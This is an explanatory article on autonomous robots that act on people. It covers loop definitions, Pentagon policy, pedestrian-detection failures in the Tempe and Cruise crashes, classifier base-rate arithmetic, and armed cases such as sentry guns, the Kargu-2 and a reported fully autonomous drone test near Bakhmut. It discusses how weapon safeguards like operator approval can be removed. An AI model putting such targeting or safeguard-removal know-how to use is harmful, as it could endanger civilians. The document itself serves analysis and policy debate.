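# Autonomous robots that act on people without human intervention: what guides their behaviour and who sets the limits

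## What does it mean for a robot to act on people without a human in the loop?

An autonomous robot senses, chooses and acts in the physical world without a person approving each act. Some of these robots act on people, which means they detect someone and then protect, move or injure them. Examples include factory arms, driverless cars, household robots, attack drones and sentry guns, although engineers, lawyers and soldiers mostly discuss these separately. The armed ones have caused the most argument, and governments have been debating them at the United Nations since 2014.

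A factory arm slows down when a worker comes near, a driverless car brakes for a pedestrian, and a sentry gun (a gun on a powered mount with cameras and no soldier behind it) turns to aim at someone crossing a field. All three follow the same four steps. A sensor takes a reading, software classifies the reading (assigns it to a category such as "person"), software chooses a response from those its designers gave it, and motors or brakes carry out the response. "Choose" means only that a computation selects one of several outputs.

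The arm's reading may be only a distance from a laser scanner, and the classification can be so crude that anything nearer than a set distance counts as a person, even a trolley. The car's software has more to work out, since it has to distinguish a pedestrian from a signpost and estimate where the pedestrian will be in a second or two to determine whether the car should brake, swerve or carry on. The gun needs a still finer classification because the figure in the field might be an enemy soldier, a farmer, or a soldier trying to surrender.

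The consequences of a mistake differ considerably among these robots. A factory arm that mistakes a trolley for a person and slows down delays work by a few seconds. A car that brakes for a shadow may get hit from behind, but braking is still usually sensible when in doubt. Detecting a person makes the arm or the car halt a dangerous action, but makes an armed sentry start one. The sentry has no equivalent of slowing down unless somebody has decided that it should hold fire when the reading is unclear.

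This sequence is close to an older definition in a study for the US Navy's research office, *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008). The study defined a robot as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts, and it counted fixed sentries and stationary factory arms as well as vehicles. It defined autonomy as the capacity to operate in the real world "without any form of external control, once the machine is activated", for extended periods and at least in some areas of operation. A machine could therefore be autonomous in one task and dependent in another. The study counted the Predator, a US military drone that a crew flies from a distance, as a robot to the extent that it made some decisions itself, such as navigation, but excluded a child's remote-controlled car because the person holding the handset controls it entirely.

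Lin and colleagues deliberately set aside free will, personhood and whether machines can really think. The definition doesn't depend on those questions, because we can establish whether anybody was steering a robot without answering them. People still contribute to what an autonomous robot does, but they do so beforehand. Someone set the arm's safe distance, someone defined what a target looks like for the gun's software, and someone switched it on. After that, the robot's behaviour depends on its surroundings. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, which draws on experience with civilian robots, describes autonomous systems as operating without human intervention on the basis of "interaction with their environment".

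### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers sort these machines by what a person can still do after activation. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each act. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can veto. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or veto what the machine does. The terms also apply reasonably well to unarmed machines. A driverless car brakes at a crossing with nobody in the loop, and few pedestrians would want it to wait for a person's approval.

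The US Department of Defense defines its own categories in Directive 3000.09, whose current version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). A semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets" without further intervention by an operator. Autonomous weapons include operator-supervised weapons, which let an operator stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) pairs semi-autonomous with "in the loop", operator-supervised with "on the loop", and full autonomy with "out of the loop".

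The pairing is only approximate. For a weapon to count as semi-autonomous, the Directive requires a person to select the target or group of targets, but not to approve every shot. The category also includes some missiles that lock on to a target only after launch, provided the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that only the chosen target will be in front of the seeker at that moment. The classification therefore depends partly on what the crew does before firing. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a Washington think tank's analysis from before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the Directive did not require a human in the loop and that the phrase appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. Outlook India (2026) notes that the loop terms also have no agreed legal force internationally.

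Where the Pentagon draws the line depends heavily on what counts as a "specific target group". The term covers a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes an awkward case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the swarm arrives. If the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one, software is doing at least some of the selecting, based on a human decision about a formation that no longer exists.

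A weapon's technical sophistication has little to do with whether it counts as autonomous. The Congressional Research Service observes that the Directive's definitions rest on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) adds that some autonomous weapons use no artificial intelligence. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy radar transmitters by itself in the early 1990s, and according to Just Security, it arguably met the Pentagon's technical definition of an autonomous weapon. A drone sophisticated enough to steer by camera through heavy radio jamming, however, may still need an operator to approve its target.

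When the machine selects the target, the user knows less about what will happen. A Red Cross position paper, ICRC (2026), stresses that the user of an autonomous weapon cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when and where. The weapon compares sensor readings with a target profile, the set of readings it treats as a target. The ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* gives the shape of a military vehicle and the movement of a person as examples, and concludes that the vehicle or the victim triggers the strike. One could describe a driverless car in the same way, since a pedestrian triggers the braking and no engineer knew which pedestrian it would be, but this troubles nobody because the braking benefits the pedestrian.

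Governments have only partly agreed on a shared definition. A UN group of experts adopted a non-binding report on 4 September 2026. The subtitle of EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) raises the question of whether the result was "consensus without agreement". The campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained that negotiators had diluted the text in the last hours, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

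### What a machine can do and what it may do

A weapon's capabilities alone do not settle which category it belongs in. One example is the Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril. It launches from a tube and unfolds its wings, and its armed versions are loitering munitions, which stay in the air until there is a target and then fly into it. According to Michigan Public's *He created Oculus headsets as a teenager* (2024), crews can program Anduril's drones before takeoff to find and strike a target without a remote pilot. Anduril said in Aviation Week's *Anduril Introduces Loitering Munition Warheads For Altius Drones* that the Altius had demonstrated target recognition and coordinated autonomous strikes.

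Users reportedly do not run the drone as an autonomous weapon, although that description makes it sound like one. Just Security, citing a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, reports that once the drone has identified a possible target, the operator must still decide whether to engage or abort. The War Zone's *Our First Look At The ALTIUS-700M Loitering Munition Obliterating A Target* (2024) describes a 2023 demonstration in which one soldier controlled two drones, one carrying sensors and the other a warhead. The drones searched for signals and found an anti-aircraft missile site. The soldier then marked the site as hostile and authorised the strike, and the software sent the sensor drone to inspect the damage. The machines handled the sensing, the acting and much of the classifying, while the soldier decided whether to strike.

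The claims about what the Altius can do come largely from Anduril, which sells it, and the drone's record in Ukraine is poor. Garfinkle (2026) writes in *Inside Anduril* that Altius drones reportedly crashed, missed targets and struggled against Russian jamming, so much that Ukrainian forces largely stopped using them. Anduril says that Ukraine still uses them, though its chief executive conceded that the drone did not match Ukraine's needs. The operator's approval also has to reach the drone over a radio link. Anduril told The War Zone that onboard software manages the final attack after the command, so losing the link at that stage need not matter. Losing it before the command matters a great deal, because a drone that has found a target can then abandon the attack, wait, or attack without approval. Anduril's founder has advertised the Altius partly by saying that it needs no guidance after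 launch.

The Directive's wording does not quite settle how to classify such a drone. On a literal reading, a weapon that "can" select and engage targets is autonomous however its owners use it. In Just Security's reading, a weapon is fully autonomous if it is both able and authorised to select and engage targets by itself. This reading seems more useful for describing what happens in the field, but it has the uncomfortable result that a change in authorisation can move a drone from one category to another without any change to the drone itself.

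The Altius is not unusual in this respect. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, a study of such weapons since the 1980s, found that makers advertise most existing models as having a human in the loop, with operators who authorise strikes and can call them off. This advertising is weak evidence of how crews use the weapons in combat. Russia's V2U drone, the usual contrast, can reportedly perceive, select and attack a target with no operator involved. However, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) holds that Russia has only come closest to true end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself, and that nobody has yet fielded it.

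The United States may also be loosening its rules. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 describes current practice as "human in the loop" but foresees a move to systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current practice, so the reply can be true even if the doctrine's forecast is right. In June, a presidential memorandum ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days.

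### Where a limit can sit

A person in the loop can veto a robot's action and may also feel morally reluctant to let it proceed. A robot that acts "without ethical qualms" has no equivalent of this reluctance unless someone builds a substitute, such as the roboticist Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, a software component that checks a proposed use of force against encoded rules. The phrase does not imply cruelty, and Lin and colleagues even counted the robot's lack of anger and stress as an advantage.

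If reluctance will not hold the robot back, people have to limit it, and they can do so in four places. One is the hardware. A metal stop can keep a sentry gun's mount from swinging towards a village, and a factory can buy an arm with motors too weak to break a bone. Another is the software, which can cap the arm's speed or block the gun from firing outside a mapped area. Directive 3000.09 requires limits of this sort. Weapons must finish an attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else break off or get further input from the operator.

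The operator's orders are a third place to set limits. In armed forces, these orders include the rules of engagement, which specify when, where, against whom and how a force may use its weapons. In a factory, they might include an instruction to switch the arm off before cleaning it. The last place is law or contract. The law of war binds whoever uses a weapon, and a supplier can set its own terms by contract. The AI company Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its models. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes the chief executive's reason, that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons".

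These limits differ most in who can remove them and how fast. Removing a metal stop takes a wrench and access to the gun. A commander can change an order by radio. A law or a contract can act only through the people who built and deployed the gun, and may not work at all; it has no effect at the moment the mount turns. These differences are a good reason to use several limits at once. A 2020 report by the Red Cross and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, summarised in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, also concluded that human control over force needs a combination of measures, including restrictions on the type of target.

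Just Security attributes the requirement that an operator approve an Altius drone's attack to both the system's design and standard operating procedure. How easily an army can remove that requirement depends on whether the software enforces it. If the software will not start an attack without the operator's signal, an army that wants the drone to act alone must first get the code changed. If only the procedure requires the signal, a commander can drop the requirement in the middle of a battle.

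## How does a robot tell that a person is there, and who the person is?

Before a robot acts on a person, its software may do up to three jobs. Detection picks out the sensor readings that come from a human. Tracking links readings over time, so that a figure at the kerb and a figure in the road a second later are treated as one person with a speed and a direction. Classification gives the person a status that affects what the robot does next, such as worker, child, civilian, fighter or someone surrendering.

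Many robots do not need all three of detection, tracking and status. A factory scanner that stops a robot arm when anything comes close needs only detection. A driverless car also needs tracking, but it can mostly ignore status because it should avoid hitting anyone. An autonomous weapon meant to attack fighters and spare everyone else needs all three.

Mistakes in any of these tasks matter more in a robot than on a computer screen. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a perception model that is harmless by itself can be hazardous once a machine acts on its output, because the machine's motion can amplify an error before anything corrects it.

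### Detecting a person

Driverless cars usually carry several kinds of sensor because each kind has its own weaknesses. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the sensors on a car involved in a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software. A lidar on the roof measured distances in all directions, out to more than 100 metres, by timing the return of laser pulses. Eight radars did the same with radio waves, at up to 180 metres. Eleven cameras helped to classify objects and read traffic lights, and twelve ultrasonic sensors covered the nearest five metres.

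Lidar and radar work in the dark and measure distance well, but they show only rough shapes. Ordinary cameras show clothing and posture if there is enough light. Thermal cameras, which are common on military equipment, show a warm body at night but lose much of the detail of the person's clothing.

A camera-based detector draws boxes around parts of an image and gives each box a score between 0 and 1 for how confidently it matches a person. Engineers set a threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it. A low threshold makes a self-driving car brake for false detections, but raising it makes the car miss some real pedestrians.

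The choice of confidence threshold can matter as much as the choice of detector, so a miss rate means little without its threshold. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on pictures of 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. The best detector missed 1.2% of them when it kept every detection and 10.8% at a threshold of 0.75. Another missed 7.2% and 60.6% at the same settings.

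The detectors did worse on people standing with their legs together, people with straight arms, and people seen from the side. The side view is the most troubling, because a pedestrian seen from the side is typically crossing in front of the car. Hiding the lower body, as a parked car does, hurt detection more than hiding the head or shoulders. However, the detectors worked from single still images without lidar or radar, so the rates do not apply directly to a moving car.

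Khoshkdahan and colleagues also collect earlier findings about which people detectors miss. Detectors missed children about 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults. The miss rate for women was 1.19% higher than for men, and precision (the share of detections that are correct) was 2.8% lower for darker-skinned people in low light. A later study found stronger biases at night, but it relied on fewer than 5,000 hand-labelled pedestrians in each dataset. The gap for children looks the largest, although the studies used different measures.

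Face detection matters more for a household robot than for a car, and research on it has found similar results for skin tone. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that detectors consistently did worse on darker-skinned faces. The results for sex conflict, with one study finding that detectors did better on women's faces and another that they did better on men's.

Clothing that helps drivers notice a pedestrian can make the person harder for a car's sensors to detect. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, dressed an adult-sized dummy in black, in white, in a reflective jacket and in reflective strips like those on road workers' clothing. Honda and Mazda cars with automatic braking hit the dummy when it wore the strips, as Planetizen (2025) reports, and some systems did worse with the strips than with plain black clothing.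 David Kidd, who wrote the study, said that moving strips help drivers recognise a walking person but "probably confounded" the sensors, as quoted in Safety + Health Magazine.

IIHS had earlier found that automatic braking for pedestrians reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall (*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, 2025). According to Carsales, the benefit is negligible on dark roads, and most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night. These are driver-assistance systems in ordinary cars, and a driverless car with lidar should cope better with darkness. But the high-visibility strips that identify a road worker to a driver made the worker harder for some cars to detect, which is a problem for anyone hoping to use clothing to identify people to robots.

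### Keeping track of a person

To avoid a person, the car's software has to match each new sensor reading to an earlier one, work out the person's speed and direction, and predict where they will be when the car arrives. The prediction also depends on how the software categorises what it detects, because a bicycle in a traffic lane will probably keep to the lane, while a pedestrian may walk straight across it. If the category is wrong, the predicted path can be wrong even when the sensors work perfectly.

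This happened in Tempe on the night of 18 March 2018. Elaine Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. The Uber car was travelling at about 44 mph with an operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB reconstructed what the software recorded:

| Seconds before impact | Category assigned | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; outside the car's path |
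| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Alternating between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected her early and kept detecting her. But each time the software changed how it classified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not use her past movement to predict her path. It treated any object classified as "other" as stationary. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

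The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held off braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay, which it called action suppression, so that the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. The company was worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer avoid a crash within Uber's braking limits, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, as designed. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked only after the impact.

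The car had time to stop. By a rough calculation, a car doing 44 mph needs about 40 metres, or around two seconds of travel, to stop within Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly the software could brake. Radar had detected Herzberg more than three seconds before the car came that close to her. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. In simulations that assumed ideal sensors, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the crash and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three.

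The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its category changed, and to brake as hard as the software's limits allowed even when braking could not prevent a crash.

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco tracked a pedestrian for more than half a minute and then lost track of her. Its operator, Cruise, commissioned the engineering firm Exponent to find out why and filed the analysis with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). The woman had been crossing the road against the signal and had paused in the lane next to the taxi's, where a human driver in a Nissan hit her at about 22 mph, 2.9 seconds before the taxi reached her. The taxi's software had predicted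 paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only for conflicts with the taxi's own route.

Within a second of the Nissan hitting the woman, the taxi's software was tracking her only intermittently. She landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it struck her. The software did not send a braking command until 0.25 seconds before the collision, when it responded to an unidentified object in the way. The taxi had slowed by only half a mile an hour when it hit her.

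The software then wrongly registered the impact as a side collision, because the lidar sensors it relied on had only the woman's raised leg in view and its track of her was faulty. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side collision made the taxi pull over. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map ruled out stopping there. The taxi halted 1.78 seconds after the impact, moved off again a twentieth of a second later, and dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Her legs were visible to one of its side cameras throughout. It stopped for good only because her body had made a wheel slip, which the software registered as a fault.

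Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, but that an alert one would have noticed the impact and not driven on. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that the taxi could have stopped in time. By Exponent's figures, braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact, but she landed in the lane at that instant, which would have left no time to react. Koopman's better argument concerns the two seconds before, when the taxi's sensors recorded a car hitting a pedestrian a few feet away. The taxi then carried on as if she were no longer there.

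Classification mattered less here than in Tempe because Cruise's software, when choosing its response to a collision, treated anything that was not a vehicle as a person. The changing label therefore did not affect the decision to pull over, but the software had the pedestrian's position wrong. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. According to the closing summary from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the company explained that the fault could follow a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in front of the car.

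### How often driverless cars injure pedestrians

Two crashes are a poor guide to how often such failures hurt people. The fullest current figures come from Waymo, whose taxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Over that distance they were in 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian. Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have had about 93, a reduction of 93%. In an earlier paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo estimated a 92% reduction over 56.7 million miles, so the advantage has held while the mileage has grown almost fivefold.

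The comparison depends on how Waymo estimates the 93. It counts its own crashes, whoever was at fault, from the reports that NHTSA orders operators to file. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. It then adjusts the human rate to give more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. It also raises the human injury figures because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

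Waymo concedes that no perfect like-for-like comparison exists, and that a national estimate of unreported crashes may not fit every city. Without the correction for unreported crashes, though, the benchmark would be about 63 crashes, and Waymo's 7 would still be about 89% fewer. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because twice as many crashes would still have been 85% below the corrected benchmark. The bigger reservations are that Waymo did the analysis itself and that the benchmark is an average driver rather than a careful one.

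An injury count reflects how the whole car performs, including its brakes and its caution at junctions. It is good evidence that a car with imperfect detection can still be much safer for pedestrians than a human driver. But Waymo does not break down pedestrian injuries by age or skin tone, so the figures cannot show whether its cars share the weaknesses researchers have found in detectors.

### Working out who the person is

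Determining a person's status is the hardest of the three jobs because status often isn't visible. A camera can estimate height, which is decent evidence that someone is a child, but the estimate can mislead if an adult is crouching or a parent is carrying the child. A camera can also detect a high-visibility vest, but a visitor can borrow one. A factory can give its staff radio tags, but the robot detects only the tag and assumes a worker is carrying it.

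Fighters are harder to identify than workers because many have good reason to avoid being recognised. A uniform helps, but fighters who dress like civilians differ from them in what they have been doing and what they are about to do. A man walking along a track with a rifle may be an insurgent or a farmer guarding livestock, and a camera image of him can be identical in both cases. A soldier who has watched the village for a week may be able to tell which from context that no single sensor reading contains.

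Training data has the same problem. People who label photographs can mark a pedestrian with near certainty, but they are often guessing when they label a stranger as a fighter, and software trained on those labels reproduces the guesses.

Surrender is a further difficulty because a person's status can change in a second while their face, uniform and position stay the same. The software then has to keep tracking the person but drop the old category. Uber's software in Tempe did nearly the reverse, discarding an object's track whenever its category changed. A sentry gun that kept its first classification would fire at somebody with their hands up. A soldier who is behind a wall or too badly wounded to raise an arm may also be unable to give a signal that the sensor can detect.

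Even a good classifier can flag more civilians than fighters. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 people in an area are fighters, and the classifier flags 95% of the fighters and wrongly flags 5% of the civilians. It would flag 19 fighters and 49 civilians, so 72% of the people flagged would be civilians. The error rates are invented, but the effect appears whenever a classifier is used to find something rare. Civilians outnumber fighters here by 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small fraction of them can produce more false flags than correct ones.

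In general, let *p* be the share of fighters in the population, *s* the share of fighters that the classifier flags, and *f* the share of civilians that it wrongly flags. The proportion of flagged people who are civilians is then *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *sp*]. Changing the threshold alters *s* and *f* together, while moving the weapon somewhere else alters *p*:

| Situation | Fighters per 1,000 people | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians as a share of those flagged |
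|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example (95% and 5%) | 20 | 19 | 49 | 72% |
| Stricter threshold (80% and 1%) | 20 | 16 | 10 | 38% |
| Looser threshold (99% and 15%) | 20 | 20 | 147 | 88% |
| More fighters (95% and 5%) | 200 | 190 | 40 | 17% |
| Fewer fighters (95% and 5%) | 2 | 2 | 50 | 96% |

A stricter threshold spares most of the civilians but misses four fighters instead of one, and troops under attack may well press for a looser setting. The classifier could wrongly flag only about 0.2% of civilians if it had to catch 95% of the fighters and keep civilians to one in ten of the people it flags. A second look is of limited help because errors tend to repeat, and a shovel that looks like a rifle in one frame will probably look like one in the next.

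Uber worried about false alarms because of the same arithmetic. Real emergencies are rare in ordinary driving, so false alarms can outnumber them even when the software is fairly accurate. A car's designers can accept many false alarms, but when a weapon fires at whomever it flags, each false alarm may kill a civilian.

The share of fighters also affects how far a test result can be trusted. If a developer tried the original classifier on 500 fighters and 500 civilians, it would flag 475 of the fighters and 25 of the civilians, and the developer could truthfully report that 95% of the people it flagged were fighters. In the area with 20 fighters per 1,000 people, 28% of the people the same software flags would be fighters. Anyone relying on the classifier therefore needs a reasonable estimate, from another source, of how many fighters are present.

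## What have armed robots done when left to choose targets?

The simplest way to raise the share of fighters among the people a weapon detects is to put it where civilians are not supposed to be. South Korea did this with the SGR-A1, a sentry gun that Samsung Techwin built for the Demilitarised Zone, the strip about 4 km wide between the two Koreas. Almost anyone who enters the strip from the north counts as an intruder, so although the gun's software has to tell people from animals, it rarely has to tell fighters from civilians.

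### Sentry guns

According to published descriptions from about 2007, the SGR-A1 uses cameras and infrared sensors to detect a person, and software to track them. At about ten metres, it requests an access code through a loudspeaker and checks the reply with voice recognition. If the person gives the wrong code or none, the gun can sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or fire a machine gun. The code replaces any judgement about who the person is. This is a crude test, because it would fail both a North Korean soldier trying to defect, who would not know the code, and a South Korean soldier too badly hurt to speak.

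The Register's *South Korea to field gun-cam robots on DMZ*, written before the first guns were installed, describes a simpler system. Software detects intruders and alerts human overseers, who decide on a response that the gun itself can deliver. The article reports no sign that Samsung provided for a warning before firing, and notes that the gun appears to lack speakers and microphones. This inference relies on what Samsung left out of its publicity, so it is weaker evidence than a description of how the gun challenges intruders would be.

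Sources conflict more seriously on whether the gun can fire without a human command. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported in 2007 that it had an automatic mode in which it could decide to shoot, although the Samsung engineer it interviewed thought a person should have the final say. In 2010 a Samsung Techwin spokesman told the newspaper Stars and Stripes that the robots could carry out surveillance automatically but could not fire automatically. The campaign group Human Rights Watch supports the spokesman's account in its caption to a 2007 photograph, which says the gun fires only if a human grants the command. The photograph shows a test with a surrendering enemy soldier, so the trials included surrender.

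These accounts could all be true. A prototype may have had an automatic mode that the version in the field lacked, or the fielded version may have had the mode but the army left it switched off. As with the Altius drone, the difference matters because an army can restore a disabled mode much faster than it can obtain a missing one. There is no public report of an SGR-A1 shooting a real intruder, so the gun's record doesn't settle the question.

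The history of another South Korean gun, DoDAAM's Super aEgis II, is clearer. One of the company's engineers told the BBC in 2015 that the original version of the turret, which carries a heavy machine gun, could fire by itself. Customers asked for safeguards because they were worried that the gun might make a mistake. An operator now has to enter a password to unlock the gun and then give a separate command before it can shoot. By DoDAAM's account, it added these steps at its customers' request and no law required them. A less cautious buyer could presumably ask the company to remove them.

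Israel's guns along the Gaza border have needed a person to fire them from the start, as the army wanted. An operator in a control room watches the camera pictures and aims and fires the gun remotely. When Israel was preparing to install the guns in 2007, Defense News reported that officers hoped the sensors and guns would eventually work together without a person, but meant to keep a person involved at least in the first phase.

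A remotely fired gun needs a working link to its operator, and an enemy can attack that link. On 7 October 2023, Hamas used small drones to strike communications towers and remote-controlled guns on the border as its fighters crossed. A gun that could fire by itself might have kept working after losing contact, but nobody could have checked whether the people in front of it were attackers. It could have shot the wrong people, which is what DoDAAM's customers feared.

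### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Drones have the same weakness, and it affects them far more often because armies routinely jam the radio signals that connect them to their pilots. The first widely reported case of a drone hunting people without such a link comes from Libya's civil war. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya described attacks in 2020 on forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar as they retreated from the Tripoli government's troops. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, made by STM, that flies into its target and explodes.

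The panel called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon and wrote that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it summed up as "fire, forget and find". It reported that uncrewed combat aircraft *or* autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 pursued the convoys and retreating troops, so a reader cannot tell which machine attacked whom. It also described what the drones were programmed to do, but it did not trace any particular strike from launch to impact or attribute a specific death to a Kargu-2 that had chosen its own target. Many news reports concluded that a robot had killed people by its own choice, which the panel's account does not establish.

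STM disputes that the drone was autonomous. According to Just Security, the company maintains that a human operator is meant to carry out the Kargu-2's precision strikes from start to finish. Its chief executive said in 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. STM has good reason to deny selling the first robot to kill on its own, and its statement about how the drone is meant to be used does not rule out other uses. But the panel published no logs or recovered software that would contradict STM, so the Libyan case shows at most that an autonomous attack was possible.

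### The test near Bakhmut

New Scientist reported a more definite claim in June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said at a press event organised by Ukraine's embassy that autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers near Bakhmut about two years earlier.

Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian account of the New Scientist article, reports that ten quadcopters were sent to search a defined stretch of the front in what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator" mode, in which they were to destroy anything their recognition software picked up. They flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to full autonomy, which left the operators with no video and no way to intervene. After the test, the unit sent piloted drones to inspect the area. *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’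 drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tyson, 2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying that these found a couple of dead soldiers and one destroyed truck.

People chose where and when these drones would search, and the drones selected the targets. If the description is right, the software did not distinguish fighters from civilians, or the fit from the wounded. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Civilians' only protection was the unit's belief that none were there, much as the South Korean gun relies on the Demilitarised Zone being empty. The front-line strip near Bakhmut probably did hold very few civilians in 2024, but a quadcopter, unlike a fixed sentry gun, can drift or misread its position. The same mode would also endanger Ukrainian soldiers. UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* relays the view of the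 technology site Ars Technica that such an attack needs careful planning and risks both friendly fire and civilian deaths.

The evidence for the deaths is poor. Kokhanovskyy sells drones and supplied the technology, and he was not present at the test. There is no recording of the attack. Pictures taken afterwards by the piloted drones could show that men were dead and a truck was wrecked, but not what had killed the men, because the front line was full of artillery and other drones. The date is also uncertain. Glavcom places the test two years before the report and also during Ukraine's counter-offensive, yet the main counter-offensive around Bakhmut took place in 2023. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) puts it around the middle of 2024 and adds that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it and probably will not. According to the same article,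 better evidence may never appear, because a drone that flies without a data link leaves no operator's log and no video feed. This makes it hard for an army to prove that an attack was lawful, or for an investigator to prove that it was not.

Amy McAuliffe, a weapons technology specialist, raises a different doubt in *Lethal algorithms*, about whether the drones selected their targets independently. McAuliffe points to reports that somebody had programmed them before the flight. The answer depends on what the programming contained. If it held the coordinates of a known trench or truck, the drones were closer to small cruise missiles. If it held only the boundary of an area and a set of object types, as Kokhanovskyy describes it, the software chose the targets in the ordinary sense. Every autonomous weapon has programming of the second kind, so it doesn't count against the weapon's autonomy.

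It is also unclear whether the test was a military success. The test used ten drones, and the inspection found about two bodies and a truck. Nobody has published what happened to the other drones, or how many targets a human pilot would have hit with ten drones.

### Ukraine's rule on confirming targets

Kokhanovskyy said the test did not lead to wider use because Ukraine's defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. Software may search, recognise and steer, but a person must take part in identifying and confirming the target. Major Danylo Polozhukhno of the 21st Separate Unmanned Systems Regiment, who was not involved in the test, said his unit always keeps an operator in control and does not use drones that select and strike targets by themselves.

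The rule explains why there was no second "Terminator" mission, but not how the first went ahead. The ministry may have allowed an exception, or the unit may have acted without one. The rule's status is also uncertain. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that ministry rules require humans to verify targets, but also that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons. Kokhanovskyy says officials are already talking to defence companies about relaxing the rule.

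Ukraine has continued testing. Mykhailo Fedorov, defence minister until shortly before, told The New York Times in the summer of 2026 that Ukraine had tried out a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* lists the targets as fuel stores and military equipment, and no deaths from these attacks have become public. This is an easier case than Bakhmut because a fuel tank cannot surrender and a camera can recognise it more reliably than it can recognise a fighter. The attacks are still hard to reconcile with a rule that a person must confirm each target, unless the rule exempts tests.

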